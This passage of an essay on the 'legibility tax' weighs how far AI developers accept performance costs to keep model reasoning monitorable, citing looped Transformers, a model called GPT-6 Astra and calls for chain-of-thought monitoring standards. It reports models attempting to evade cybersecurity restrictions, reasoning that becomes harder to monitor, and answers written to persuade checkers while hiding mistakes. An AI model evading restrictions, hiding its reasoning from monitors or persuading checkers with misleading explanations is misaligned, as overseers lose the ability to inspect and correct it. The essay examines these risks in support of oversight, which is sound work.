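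The accept-or-reject calculation also favours legibility here. A false finding that a system is safe could do great harm, and people may have no way to check it except by reading the argument. But Leike warns that delay is still harmful even without competition, because alignment research has to keep up with AI capabilities. Slow rounds of checkability training could therefore be a bigger obstacle than the extra compute.

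### What developers have accepted and refused

A more pessimistic view is that developers will drop any safety measure that reduces performance. The recent evidence is about whether people can read a model's reasoning, not whether they can check its answers, but the commercial pressure is similar.

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a 2026 essay, explains why written reasoning is a bottleneck. A model has to turn its intermediate results into words, then turn the words back into its internal form before it can continue. It could avoid this by feeding the internal result, a list of thousands of numbers, straight back into itself, but people can't yet read such lists.

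Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that OpenAI used a related technique in part of GPT-6 Astra. In a looped Transformer, information passes through the same block of the network several times without the model writing anything down in between. Studies have found that this can match a standard design's performance with 50% to 90% less compute. At those rates, a developer who kept the standard design would use two to ten times as much compute, a tax of 100% to 900% by Leike's measure.

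OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, OpenAI gave up some possible savings, but outsiders couldn't tell how much because he left the details of the design for later. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

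OpenAI also released Astra after finding that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation that other results, including fewer attempts to evade cybersecurity restrictions, made it "confident in still deploying this model". But OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers used Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

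These decisions show that developers will accept some tradeoffs. OpenAI used extra computing for monitoring, which didn't make its model less capable, and DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to make its model's reasoning more readable. Neither case suggests that a company would give up a quarter of its model's right answers, as in the 2024 experiment. OpenAI said in 2025 that accepting slightly lower capability for better monitoring might become necessary as models entered higher-stakes use, which is a weaker commitment than accepting the loss now.

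Common rules could change the incentives, because a company that accepts the legibility tax loses fewer customers if its competitors accept it too. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring chains of thought, with careful technical specifications. A standard for legibility would need to limit how many wrong answers human checkers accept, including answers written to persuade them. If it required only clear writing, a company could comply with fluent explanations that hide mistakes.
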